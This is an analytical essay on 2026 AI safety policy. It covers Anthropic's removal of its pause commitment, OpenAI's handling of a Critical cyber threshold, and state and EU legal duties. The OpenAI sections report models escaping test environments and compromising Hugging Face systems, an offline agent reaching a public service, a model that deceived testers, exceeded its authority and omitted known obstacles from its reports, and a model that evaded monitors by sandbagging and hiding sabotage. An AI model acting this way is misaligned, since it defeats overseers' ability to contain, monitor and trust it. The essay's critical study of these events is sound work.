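On February 10, 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the next threshold for AI research, but called the necessary judgements "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway, as it had promised for future models clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic replaced the whole policy two weeks later.

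The central reason was a collective action problem. The old policy required Anthropic to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its rivals did. Anthropic now argued that society cares about the total risk from all developers. It said that if one careful company paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on advanced models.

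A calculation with invented figures shows what this argument depends on. Suppose each of three developers has an independent 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The total risk is

1 − 0.98³ = 5.9%

If one of them pauses, its risk disappears, and the others behave as before, the total falls to 4.0 percent. But if the pause makes the others less careful and raises their risk to 3 percent each, the total is 1 − 0.97², which is also 5.9 percent, so the pause achieves nothing. It would still help if their risk rose only to 2.5 percent each, but would do harm if it rose to 4 percent. If the careful developer's own risk is only 1 percent, a rise of about half a percentage point in each rival's risk cancels the benefit.

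The case for dropping the pause therefore depends on how strongly rivals would react, which Anthropic did not estimate in its announcement or policy. Any of the three developers can make the same argument. If they all do, none of them pauses, even though a joint pause would remove the whole 5.9 percent.

Anthropic's two further reasons were that its thresholds had proved ambiguous, which made it difficult to persuade governments and other companies to act, and that some safeguards at the highest levels might be impossible for one company to implement alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that compliance was easy, but decided this would go against the policy's purpose.

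The second reason is a good one. A promise to meet an impossible standard amounts to a promise to stop indefinitely, and if nobody expects a company to keep it, a smaller promise may be more credible. Ambiguity is a weaker reason to drop the pause. In unclear cases, Anthropic had applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution, so the rule had still worked inside the company. But the ambiguity did weaken Anthropic's argument that others should act.

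A pause commitment also gives a company a reason to decide that its model hasn't reached the threshold. Anthropic's record fits this worry. The company could manage the ASL-3 requirements, and it applied them when in doubt. But in February 2026 it ruled out the AI research threshold on evidence it found uncomfortably subjective. METR, in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, did not think Anthropic had adequately supported its conclusion that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. In November, after removing the pause, Anthropic declared a demanding version of the threshold met. Removing the pause may have made this declaration easier, but Anthropic's models had also improved, and a company about to sell shares has legal reasons to be candid.

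### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Holden Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic by then, argued for the change. He acknowledged in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that some people would be upset about the move away from "hard commitments". But he pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and that every version had included a warning that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers weren't keeping similar ones.

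In Anthropic's defense, the earlier escape clause meant that the pause was never unconditional. But the clause also meant that the old policy already addressed the collective action problem, so Anthropic could have kept the pause and waited to see whether it needed to use the clause. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that the situation it fears, a careful company pausing while careless ones continue, "has not yet arisen". It changed the rule because it thought that situation was likely, although the clause's condition had not been met.

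Before the change, Anthropic was committed to a pause unless its rivals' conduct gave it a reason to revise that commitment, but now it is committed to a delay only if their conduct meets certain conditions.

| Situation when safeguards are not ready | 2023 to 2025 | Since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no rival will soon have a comparable model | Pause | Delay until there is a strong safety argument or the lead is gone |
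| Strong evidence that all close rivals can make a strong safety case | Pause | Delay until Anthropic at least matches their protections |
| A close rival has weak safeguards | Pause, unless Anthropic revises the policy | No commitment to delay |
| Nobody can tell how good rivals' safeguards are | Pause | No commitment to delay |

The situations in the last two rows are probably the most common, because companies disclose little about their security and a single careless rival rules out the second row. Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match any rival that has a much better safeguard at similar cost, but not necessarily to delay in order to do so. Since April 2026, the policy has stated that Anthropic may pause in other circumstances too, which was already true. It now adds that the company would "strongly consider" doing so, which commits it to very little.

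Critics focused more on what people had believed about the policy than on its escape clause. One LessWrong commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled that in almost every conversation on the subject, Anthropic employees had called the policy an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. The commenter made an exception for Karnofsky, whose statements had seemed consistent. Another commenter disagreed about Karnofsky, citing his paper advocating if-then commitments. Karnofsky's position holds up better, because the paper proposed an escape clause for competition.

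The company as a whole is harder to defend. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opened by describing the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. A reader could reasonably have read that as a firm promise.

thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, counted a commitment not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous among those Anthropic had abandoned. He also asked how much Anthropic had benefited from people who acted on its promises. The benefit may have been considerable. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes as Anthropic's chief executive that the company has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom joined because it was known for some responsible practice. He doesn't mention the pause, but it was one of Anthropic's best-known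 promises. People who took a job partly because of it can't easily undo that decision, which is a good reason to give long notice before changing such a commitment.

Dropping the pause commitment looks like relaxation, though Anthropic's reasons for it reflect some learning. The company acted before any model had forced it to choose between pausing and breaking its word, and it was unusually open about its reasons. But its own tests suggested that the commitment might soon matter, and the company skipped the intermediate step of keeping the pause with more precise exit conditions.

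### What replaced it

The new policy relies more on disclosure. In its Risk Reports, Anthropic must explain how dangerous its models are, whether their benefits justify the risk, and where its safeguards differed from those described in the previous report. GovAI says frameworks like this provided a basis for laws in California, New York and the European Union, so a change in Anthropic's approach can affect other companies.

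The Frontier Safety Roadmap is a public list of goals with target dates. Anthropic calls them "public goals" rather than hard commitments and grades its own progress. It also promises to try not to make a goal less ambitious just because it can't achieve it. This separates changing a goal because of something Anthropic has learned from relaxing it because it is too hard to meet, although Anthropic decides which reason explains a change.

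Anthropic has already completed one goal. In February 2026, it planned to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks in its filters for chemical and biological weapons. The method had to match or exceed everyone in the company's bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders who find such flaws, by January 1, 2027. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company built an automated system, compared it with bounties it had run between April 20 and September 11, and completed the goal on October 6, almost three months early. It then moved the goal to a public archive.

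That is a good result, and the dated record makes it easier to check. It doesn't show how Anthropic would behave if a goal conflicted with a launch, because the roadmap doesn't require the company to hold back a model when it misses a date. The old policy could, at least on paper, require Anthropic to hold back a model.

### The automated-research threshold

Version 3.0 described one threshold as AI compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into a single year. Readers noticed that this could mean either that AI capabilities improved twice as fast or that researchers became twice as productive. In version 3.1, Anthropic chose the first meaning, which is harder to reach because doubling researchers' productivity doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress. Anthropic said on its website that the edit did not significantly change the policy's substance, though the policy's changelog refers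 to "some substantive changes" to match the original intent.

In version 3.4, Anthropic decided that the threshold is met only if progress with AI's help is at least twice as fast as both the rate expected without that help and the fastest earlier rate sustained over at least three generations of models. For example, if progress would have slowed to 0.8 times that earlier rate without AI but runs at 1.8 times that rate with it, AI has more than doubled the pace compared with what would have happened otherwise (1.8 / 0.8 = 2.25). The threshold is still not met, because progress is less than twice as fast as the earlier rate.

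Anthropic's explanation is plausible. The threshold should capture the start of a process in which AI speeds up AI research, which then speeds up further. If AI only offsets a slowdown from other causes, progress could continue at a steady rate. Still, the revision came at an awkward time, taking effect on July 8, only a week before the date by which METR thinks Anthropic may have crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models at that date was low.

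The definitions have become longer and more specific, as thezvi observes in *Anthropic Risk Report* under the heading "The Rules Are Serious But Not Literal". Precise rules are harder to evade when they are written well in advance, but Anthropic was adding precision while its models were close to the threshold, and both revisions made the threshold harder to meet.

However, Anthropic declared the threshold met on November 10, so the July change can have delayed the declaration by at most 125 days. A company determined to avoid the threshold could have revised it again. Zinner found nothing dated after the August Risk Report on Anthropic's policy page, which suggests that version 3.4 was still in force two days after the declaration.

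### After the declaration

The declaration came 259 days after Anthropic dropped the pause. The 2025 policy had included a similar threshold, for models able to cause a "dramatic acceleration" in effective scaling, which is roughly the growth of effective compute. If a model had crossed that threshold under the 2025 policy, Anthropic would have had to pause unless the required safeguards were ready. Because the definitions differ and the safeguards might have been ready, it is unclear whether the old rule would have required a pause in November, but Anthropic probably would have had to decide whether one was necessary.

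Under the current policy, Anthropic's main responses are security research, extensive logging of its AI development, systematic tests of its models' behaviour and better searches for jailbreaks. It had put versions of all four on its roadmap in February, so they didn't depend on the threshold. Its recommendations for the whole industry are much stronger security and a strong argument that even a malicious insider could not use the models to help cause a catastrophe, but Anthropic states in the policy that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

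One duty does depend on the threshold. If Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed it, any significantly redacted Risk Report covering that model must undergo a full outside review. But Anthropic can meet the threshold through its overall pace of progress without naming a model. The day before the declaration, it published a system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which it did not consider to have met the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other concerns where the company expects its research to go. It is therefore unclear whether the review duty has begun. It is also unclear whether the commitments tied to rivals apply yet, because they too cover models that have crossed the threshold or soon will. Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications".

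Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model. It also moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. It had already moved dozens of technical staff and fixed more than 18,000 internal security issues. Amodei said that the company had raised the standard it required before training and that no incident had prompted the delay.

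The delay is the best evidence for Karnofsky's side of the argument, since Anthropic made a substantial sacrifice in a close race though no rule required it. It isn't the only example. In October, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed the abandoned pause among his criticisms of the company. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei answered with a list of sacrifices, including the delay of Anthropic's Mythos model. thezvi agreed that the sacrifices were real but thought that other considerations had forced Anthropic to make several of them.

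Amodei still considers a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He believes Anthropic can build AI safely and writes that the company would stop if it came to believe otherwise. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi sees no explanation of how Amodei would find out he was wrong and then stop. Anthropic could partly explain this before January by giving an outside evaluator the standard it has set for pretraining, including the results that would make it wait longer.

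## OpenAI's Critical cybersecurity threshold in 2026

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model called Astra might have reached the level at which the company had a written duty to halt development. Anthropic no longer had such a duty.

### What OpenAI had committed to

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a High and a Critical threshold. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if it meets either of these conditions:

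- With the right tools, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, and write working exploits for them, without human help.
- Given only a broad goal, it can devise a new strategy for attacking well-protected targets and carry it out from start to finish.

OpenAI needs adequate safeguards for a model that reaches the High threshold only before releasing it. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI also needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. Under the framework, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard".

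The requirement is weaker than it first appears, because OpenAI can end the halt on development by specifying a standard for safeguards before the safeguards exist. The separate duty to minimise risk during development partly addresses this, but OpenAI decides what is sufficient. The framework has several pages of example safeguards for the High threshold and none for Critical. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the document before any model reached the Critical threshold.

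The framework's escape clause lets OpenAI lower its safeguards only in an area where a less careful rival has developed or released a High or Critical system. OpenAI must announce the change, judge that it won't meaningfully raise the overall risk, and share information showing that it remains more protective than the rival. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents the clause as a response to a rival's "high-risk system".

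Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. The framework also lets OpenAI release a Critical model even if no rival has, provided its safeguards are adequate. When OpenAI doesn't use the escape clause for rival releases, the Safety Advisory Group still considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models in judging whether safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI doesn't have to disclose how much weight that risk was given. OpenAI did not invoke the clause in its main posts about Astra in August and September, so nobody has yet seen how the clause's conditions work in practice.

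### From the first warning to the release

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their test environment and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Astra was not involved. The main events that followed were:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| August 7 | OpenAI announces that it cannot rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra |
| August 18 | It discloses a two-week training pause and a hold on its largest planned run, and promises to extend its framework |
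| August 28 | It restarts the large run |
| September 1 | It formally designates Astra as Critical |
| September 3 | It releases GPT-6 Astra |
| September 25–26 | It pauses work on its most capable models again |
| September 28 | It cancels the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra |
| November 18 | It cites GPT-6.1 Astra as a model held back until it could meet its safety standards |

According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company reached its conclusion about Astra on the night of August 6, after a few days of evaluations and expert assessments. It announced the conclusion the next day and paused only the internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reports that OpenAI also voluntarily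 told the White House it planned to delay the release.

Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a broader slowdown. The company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while it tested its safeguards through smaller-scale training and evaluations. Many Astra workloads also remained paused until engineers could move them to more secure systems, starting with safety research. OpenAI wrote that it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework".

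OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which contains the formal designation, reports that experts had tested Astra on a well-protected browser and operating system. The model found unknown flaws in both and combined them into working attacks. The post also reports that the large run had restarted four days earlier, though OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experiments.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 27 days after its first warning. Selected organisations received it first, and paying ChatGPT users were due to get it in the following days, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Releases New GPT-6 Astra Frontier Model*. OpenAI initially restricted the model's most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers.

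### The breach and the threshold

OpenAI's explanations differ, but neither attributes the whole slowdown to the threshold. The August 18 post gives both the Hugging Face incident and the finding about Astra as background. The September 1 post links the two-week pause to the incident alone, as does a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails*.

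The dates support the September version. OpenAI described the pause in the past tense on August 18. If the pause was over by then, it must have begun by August 4, at least two days before the company reached its conclusion about Astra.

| Measure | Likely main cause |
|---|---|
| Immediate halt to research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access | Hugging Face incident |
| Two-week pause in reinforcement learning | Hugging Face incident |
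| Hold on the largest planned run | Both; OpenAI does not separate them |
| Pause of Astra work below the new security standard | Threshold |
| Monitoring whenever Astra uses tools, beyond training and evaluation | Threshold |
| Restricted access to Astra's strongest cyber abilities | Threshold |

The threshold therefore caused a partial pause on one model, wider monitoring and a more cautious release, but the broadest stop followed a security breach. It is impossible to know whether OpenAI would have held its largest run because of Astra's test scores alone. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, the company told reporters that its new measures were part of a general tightening of standards and not just a reaction to the breach. That may be true, but the breach had already shown that OpenAI's research systems could fail to contain a model, which must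 have made the finding about Astra harder to discount.

A developer designing its own triggers should probably include one for incidents, such as a mandatory review whenever a model breaks out of its test environment. This trigger doesn't depend on a benchmark, and a breakout is difficult to hide when it has a victim outside the company.

### The second halt and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI stopped work on its most capable models again in late September, after an agent in training that was supposed to work offline reached a public chatbot service on September 20. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* reports that OpenAI first stopped the affected run and later paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for these models. The halt lasted 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

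OpenAI handled this halt better than the summer one in one respect, because it announced at the start what had to happen before work resumed. It had to verify that it had closed the gap in its network restrictions and complete further red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. It also explained which assumptions had failed. Its safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any successful attempt. A company that writes down such assumptions can use them as triggers by agreeing in advance to stop if one proves false.

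OpenAI appears to have responded more slowly than its August rules require. Under those rules, the monitoring system alerts the safety, security and research teams when it detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary. The teams are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This is a good "stop unless approved" default with a short deadline. In September, however, Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the monitor raised the alarm after 15 minutes and the run stopped about two and a half hours later. If this alarm belonged to the highest category, the teams missed their deadline by a wide margin. OpenAI has since built a control that can stop a research workload's output within 35 seconds of an order, but it will help only if people also give the order faster.

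GPT-6.1 Astra was a separate model, and the decision to hold it back had little to do with the Critical threshold. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests and sometimes exceeded its authority without asking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its assigned task and stopping it from giving up when work gets difficult. The new model was less "lazy" but "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and reporting what it had done, as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*.

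Cancelling a release a few weeks before its planned date is a substantial sacrifice and suggests that OpenAI's safety staff could influence a launch. But the company didn't lose the whole investment. It planned to train later models from the same base, according to the Russian-language site InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026).

The bar is not public, so the decision is difficult to compare with later ones. OpenAI then published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on November 17. thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's acknowledgement that the new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work, but OpenAI released them anyway. The fault may have been much milder than in GPT-6.1, but without a published bar, outsiders can't tell whether the model improved or the bar changed.

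### Did OpenAI follow its own text?

OpenAI slowed Astra's development but did not halt it. Starting August 7, it stopped the work that did not meet its new controls and continued the rest.

OpenAI has a reasonable defence. The framework requires a halt when a model reaches Critical, and in early August OpenAI had only failed to rule that out. It acted on weaker evidence than the framework required, as a cautious company should. By the time of the formal designation, it had new security requirements in place and believed its safeguards were sufficient for release, so it could argue that the condition for a halt no longer held.

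This sequence also reveals a loophole. OpenAI decides when the evidence is strong enough for a designation, so it can finish specifying its safeguards first, in which case the duty to halt never takes effect. Its account of the larger runs suggests that part of the standard was still missing in August, because it held those runs back while it "established higher bars" for their training environment. OpenAI may have complied with a strict reading of its framework, but most people who read "halt further development" in 2025 would have expected more. The simplest fix is to make the halt apply as soon as the company cannot rule out Critical, and to exempt the testing and security work needed to settle the question.

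OpenAI didn't say in its August and September posts who made these decisions. It wrote only of what "we" concluded, and didn't report whether the Safety Advisory Group recommended a full halt, a partial one or none. It could have disclosed the group's recommendation without revealing anything dangerous about the model.

OpenAI set the standard for resuming too late. The April 2025 framework specified no Critical safeguards, and OpenAI worked out stronger security requirements only in the weeks after the July incident. Some delay is understandable, since few people could have designed suitable controls for Astra in April 2025. But OpenAI should have started writing the next standard in February 2026, when it released its first model treated as High in cybersecurity. Instead, it wrote the requirements while its largest run was waiting for them, which put it under pressure that even a conscientious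 team would find hard to ignore.

OpenAI also did not update its Preparedness Framework before a model reached Critical, though it had expected to. On September 28, in its post on safety cases, OpenAI wrote that it was "working on a framework to codify these practices", but it had not published a revised Preparedness Framework by early December. Its Frontier Governance Framework, which deals with legal duties, leaves the Preparedness Framework in place. The 2025 text on Critical therefore still matters, particularly in California, where large developers must comply with the frameworks they publish.

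The posts from August and September describe many of the new controls, including stronger isolation, less internet access and continuous attacks by OpenAI's own models to test the barriers. They do not state how well these controls had to work before the large run could restart. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 text, had already called it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" for safeguards against misuse at the High level. This criticism applies even more strongly to the Critical level, for which the 2025 text gives no examples.

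Outsiders could check the model more easily than they could check the pause in training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes alignment evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and by Apollo Research. OpenAI's posts name no outsider who confirmed when training stopped, which runs continued, or whether the large run met the new requirements when it restarted. An auditor with access to the company's computing logs could have confirmed the dates without seeing the model.

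### How good were the safeguards?

In OpenAI's own tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests that tried to trick it into helping with disallowed cyber work, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave both models very difficult tasks alongside decoy systems that they could attack instead. GPT-5.6 Sol targeted the decoys in 56 percent of tests with its production safeguards off, and Astra never did.

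The UK institute's results were less favourable. In its simulations, GPT-6 Astra was more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software it relies on. OpenAI and the institute tested different behaviour, so both results may be right. But OpenAI modelled its decoy test on the Hugging Face incident, and the next failure may look quite different. A developer that relies only on its own tests when deciding whether to resume can easily miss a problem like the one the institute found.

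Monitoring is the safeguard that raises the most serious doubt. OpenAI's monitors examine a model's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down while working. In its safety overview for the launch, OpenAI admitted that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could underperform on evaluations without being caught and could sometimes hide sabotage. OpenAI stressed that the tests were deliberately hostile and that Astra violated restrictions less often overall. thezvi noted that GPT-6.2 Astra was even better at evading the monitors in some tests. He credited OpenAI with reporting its results plainly but didn't expect its precautions to be enough "if it mattered most".

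### What the slowdown cost

The monitoring system uses about 20 percent as much compute as the inference it monitors. Inference means running a model, not adjusting its weights, so the overhead is a smaller share of the company's total compute. If a training run spent 70 percent of its compute on letting the model practise tasks and 30 percent on updating it, monitoring all the practice would add 14 percent to the run's compute (0.70 × 20). OpenAI says the overhead varies considerably between workloads and that it won't bill customers for it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

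OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no monetary figure. It also never published a planned release date for GPT-6 Astra, so the length of its delay is unknown. The safeguards can also slow or stop customers' legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

OpenAI said it accepted these costs because developing and testing a powerful model inside the company had itself become risky. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) quotes its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as also wanting to start building ways for companies and countries to coordinate slowdowns. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that by the end of November, OpenAI was citing the competitive disadvantage from its September halt as a reason for common standards. It wanted developers to show that they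 had adequate safeguards before crossing agreed capability limits. The first limit would focus on whether developers could reliably monitor their models.

That proposal would fix the standard in advance, which OpenAI's framework had not done. It leaves open who would enforce the limits, according to the Greek outlet InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The appeal to competition is also convenient for a company that wants its rivals to slow down too. Still, OpenAI slowed down before any common standard existed, which gives its argument more weight than a promise would.

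### Outside views

Several journalists saw the August slowdown as a precedent. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested this might be the first public case of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* saw a framework having a real effect but doubted it would last under commercial pressure, because "the referee is absent". The federal government was still working out how to review models before release. Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) quoted President Trump telling reporters in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

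Anthropic took a different view in August, saying its guardrails already prevented behaviour that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The article observed that neither company was stopping. Anthropic's claim became less persuasive in November, when it delayed pretraining of its next model.

OpenAI gave up time it could have used to compete, as supporters say, although sceptics are right that commercial development soon resumed. The case is good evidence that a developer will slow down for several weeks when its own systems have just failed in public, but much weaker evidence that a capability threshold would have the same effect without such a failure.

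OpenAI may soon face a similar decision about AI self-improvement. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model it has released with a High rating in that category. The Critical threshold would be met by a superhuman AI research scientist, or by several months of progress at five times the 2024 pace. In cybersecurity, OpenAI warned of a possible Critical model about six months after releasing its first High one. If self-improvement follows a similar timeline, OpenAI would have until roughly May 2027 to publish the standard for ending a halt.

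## Legal duties when a developer changes its safety framework

Anthropic and OpenAI wrote their own safety frameworks, and each can change its own at any time. Until recently, the main deterrent to doing so quietly was embarrassment. California, New York and the European Union have since added legal duties. The two state laws let a developer weaken its framework if it discloses the change. The European code is stricter because it sets minimum requirements that a developer can't change.

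### California's SB 53

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which took effect in January 2026, defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or started training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Later fine-tuning counts toward the total. The framework duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose combined revenue with their affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

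A large developer must publish a framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the developer defines its capability thresholds, applies safeguards and uses outside assessors. It must also describe how the developer revisits the framework, "including any criteria that trigger updates". Because of the word "any", a developer with no such criteria can apparently just describe its yearly review. The law therefore requires developers to disclose triggers for updating the framework only if they have them.

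The law's own trigger for revisiting a framework is a yearly review, which is slow compared with AI progress. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, the time horizon of AI models would grow about tenfold between reviews. After each review, the developer updates the framework "as appropriate" and decides for itself what is appropriate.

A developer that makes a material modification to its safety framework must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The law doesn't define "material modification" (DLA Piper, 2025). It also sets no waiting period, requires no approval, and has no standard for judging the justification.

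Some duties depend on events. A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model, and a large developer's report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Neither a release nor an incident obliges the developer to reconsider its framework. The definition of an incident is also narrow, since loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury, or if the model deceived its developer in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk.

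The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. Anthropic made about that much in sales every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026, so the penalty would almost never outweigh what a manager gains by skipping a test. Several violations could add up, but bad publicity is probably the larger deterrent.

Earlier drafts were stricter. The maximum penalty was once $10 million, and an analysis for the California State Assembly describes a version that required yearly outside audits, starting in 2030, of whether developers followed their own safety protocols. Dropping the audits probably matters more than reducing the fine, since the Attorney General can't penalise a breach that nobody has found. The final law relies partly on employees to report violations instead. It protects staff who do so if they work on the risk of critical incidents,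 and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal reporting channel.

### A change one month before release

Suppose a large developer's framework promises at least eight weeks of outside testing for every major model. On June 1, with a launch planned for July 1, managers reduce the minimum to four weeks.

| Date | What the developer does | What SB 53 requires |
|---|---|---|
| June 1 | Changes the minimum to four weeks; outside testing begins | Nothing yet |
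| June 29 | Finishes four weeks of testing | Nothing |
| July 1 | Releases the model | A transparency report, plus the new framework and its justification |
| July 27 | Would have finished eight weeks of testing | Nothing |

The developer followed the framework in force at launch, so it appears to have complied with the law. Outsiders may learn of the change only on the day of the release. If managers had made the change on June 15, they could have published it on July 15, two weeks after the model came out. The developer could justify the change by saying that rivals test for only four weeks.

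The law doesn't settle whether the old text binds the developer until it publishes the new one, but a court might decide that it does. The law prohibits materially misleading statements about compliance, so the developer couldn't claim in June that it still tested for eight weeks, though it could stay silent.

Anthropic's policy requires publication by the day a change takes effect, which is stricter than the law. With a June change and a July launch, outsiders would still have only a month to object and no power to stop the launch. A better rule would delay any loosening until, say, 90 days after publication, except in emergencies. The June change would then have taken effect too late for the July launch, so managers would have had little reason to make it under pressure.

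### New York's RAISE Act

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will require large frontier developers to implement, publish and follow safety frameworks, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Hochul had objected that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", and the amendments brought it closer to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

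Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the final version uses California's $500 million revenue test. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million in the original. A higher penalty for repeat violations is sensible, though $3 million is small for companies of this size.

New York's law gives rulemaking authority to a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). This may be the law's most important addition for framework changes. California's law leaves "material modification" undefined, so a rule that defined the term or required advance notice would close much of the gap in the June example. It is uncertain whether the office's authority extends that far, and until it writes such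 a rule, New York, like California, mainly requires disclosure.

### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose AI models, and the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives them one way to show they comply. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show compliance in another way. The Code's safety chapter applies to models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones.

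The Code requires signatories to assess their frameworks at least every 12 months, and sooner if there is concern about whether the framework is adequate or whether the company is following it, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. This is close to a reassessment trigger, but whether there is such concern is a judgement that the developer makes first.

A signatory also has separate duties for each model. It must carry out the full risk management process before major deployment decisions, such as releasing a new model or significantly updating an existing one, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. It must also send a model report to the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisory body, before putting the model on the market. For its most capable models, the signatory must update the report at least every six months, with some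 exceptions, such as when the model hasn't changed. It must update the report sooner if it has reason to believe that its argument that the risk is acceptable no longer holds.

The Code also requires a developer's framework to specify trigger points during a model's life at which the developer will run lighter evaluations, defined for instance by time or training compute. The developer chooses these trigger points, so it could still choose them badly.

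In the June example, a signatory would have to record how and why it changed the framework and give the AI Office the new version within five business days. The office would know about the change more than three weeks before launch. It would also receive the model report, in which the developer must justify releasing the model. But the developer doesn't need the office's permission to launch, and the public might see only a summary.

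| Rules | Do they set a trigger for reassessment? | Must the developer set triggers? | Must it disclose a change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Yearly review only | No, but it must describe any it has for updates | Yes, publicly, within 30 days if material |
| RAISE Act | Broadly as in California, unless new rules add one | Broadly as in California | Broadly as in California |
| EU Code | Yearly, or sooner if the framework's adequacy or the company's adherence is in doubt | Yes, for lighter evaluations | Yes, to the AI Office, within five business days |

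European enforcement has barely begun. The duties for new models have applied since August 2025, but according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's powers to demand information, obtain access to models or order recalls start only on August 2, 2026. Those powers are potentially much stronger than a $1 million fine, but four months is too short to tell how readily the Commission will use them.

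### Enforcement in the United States

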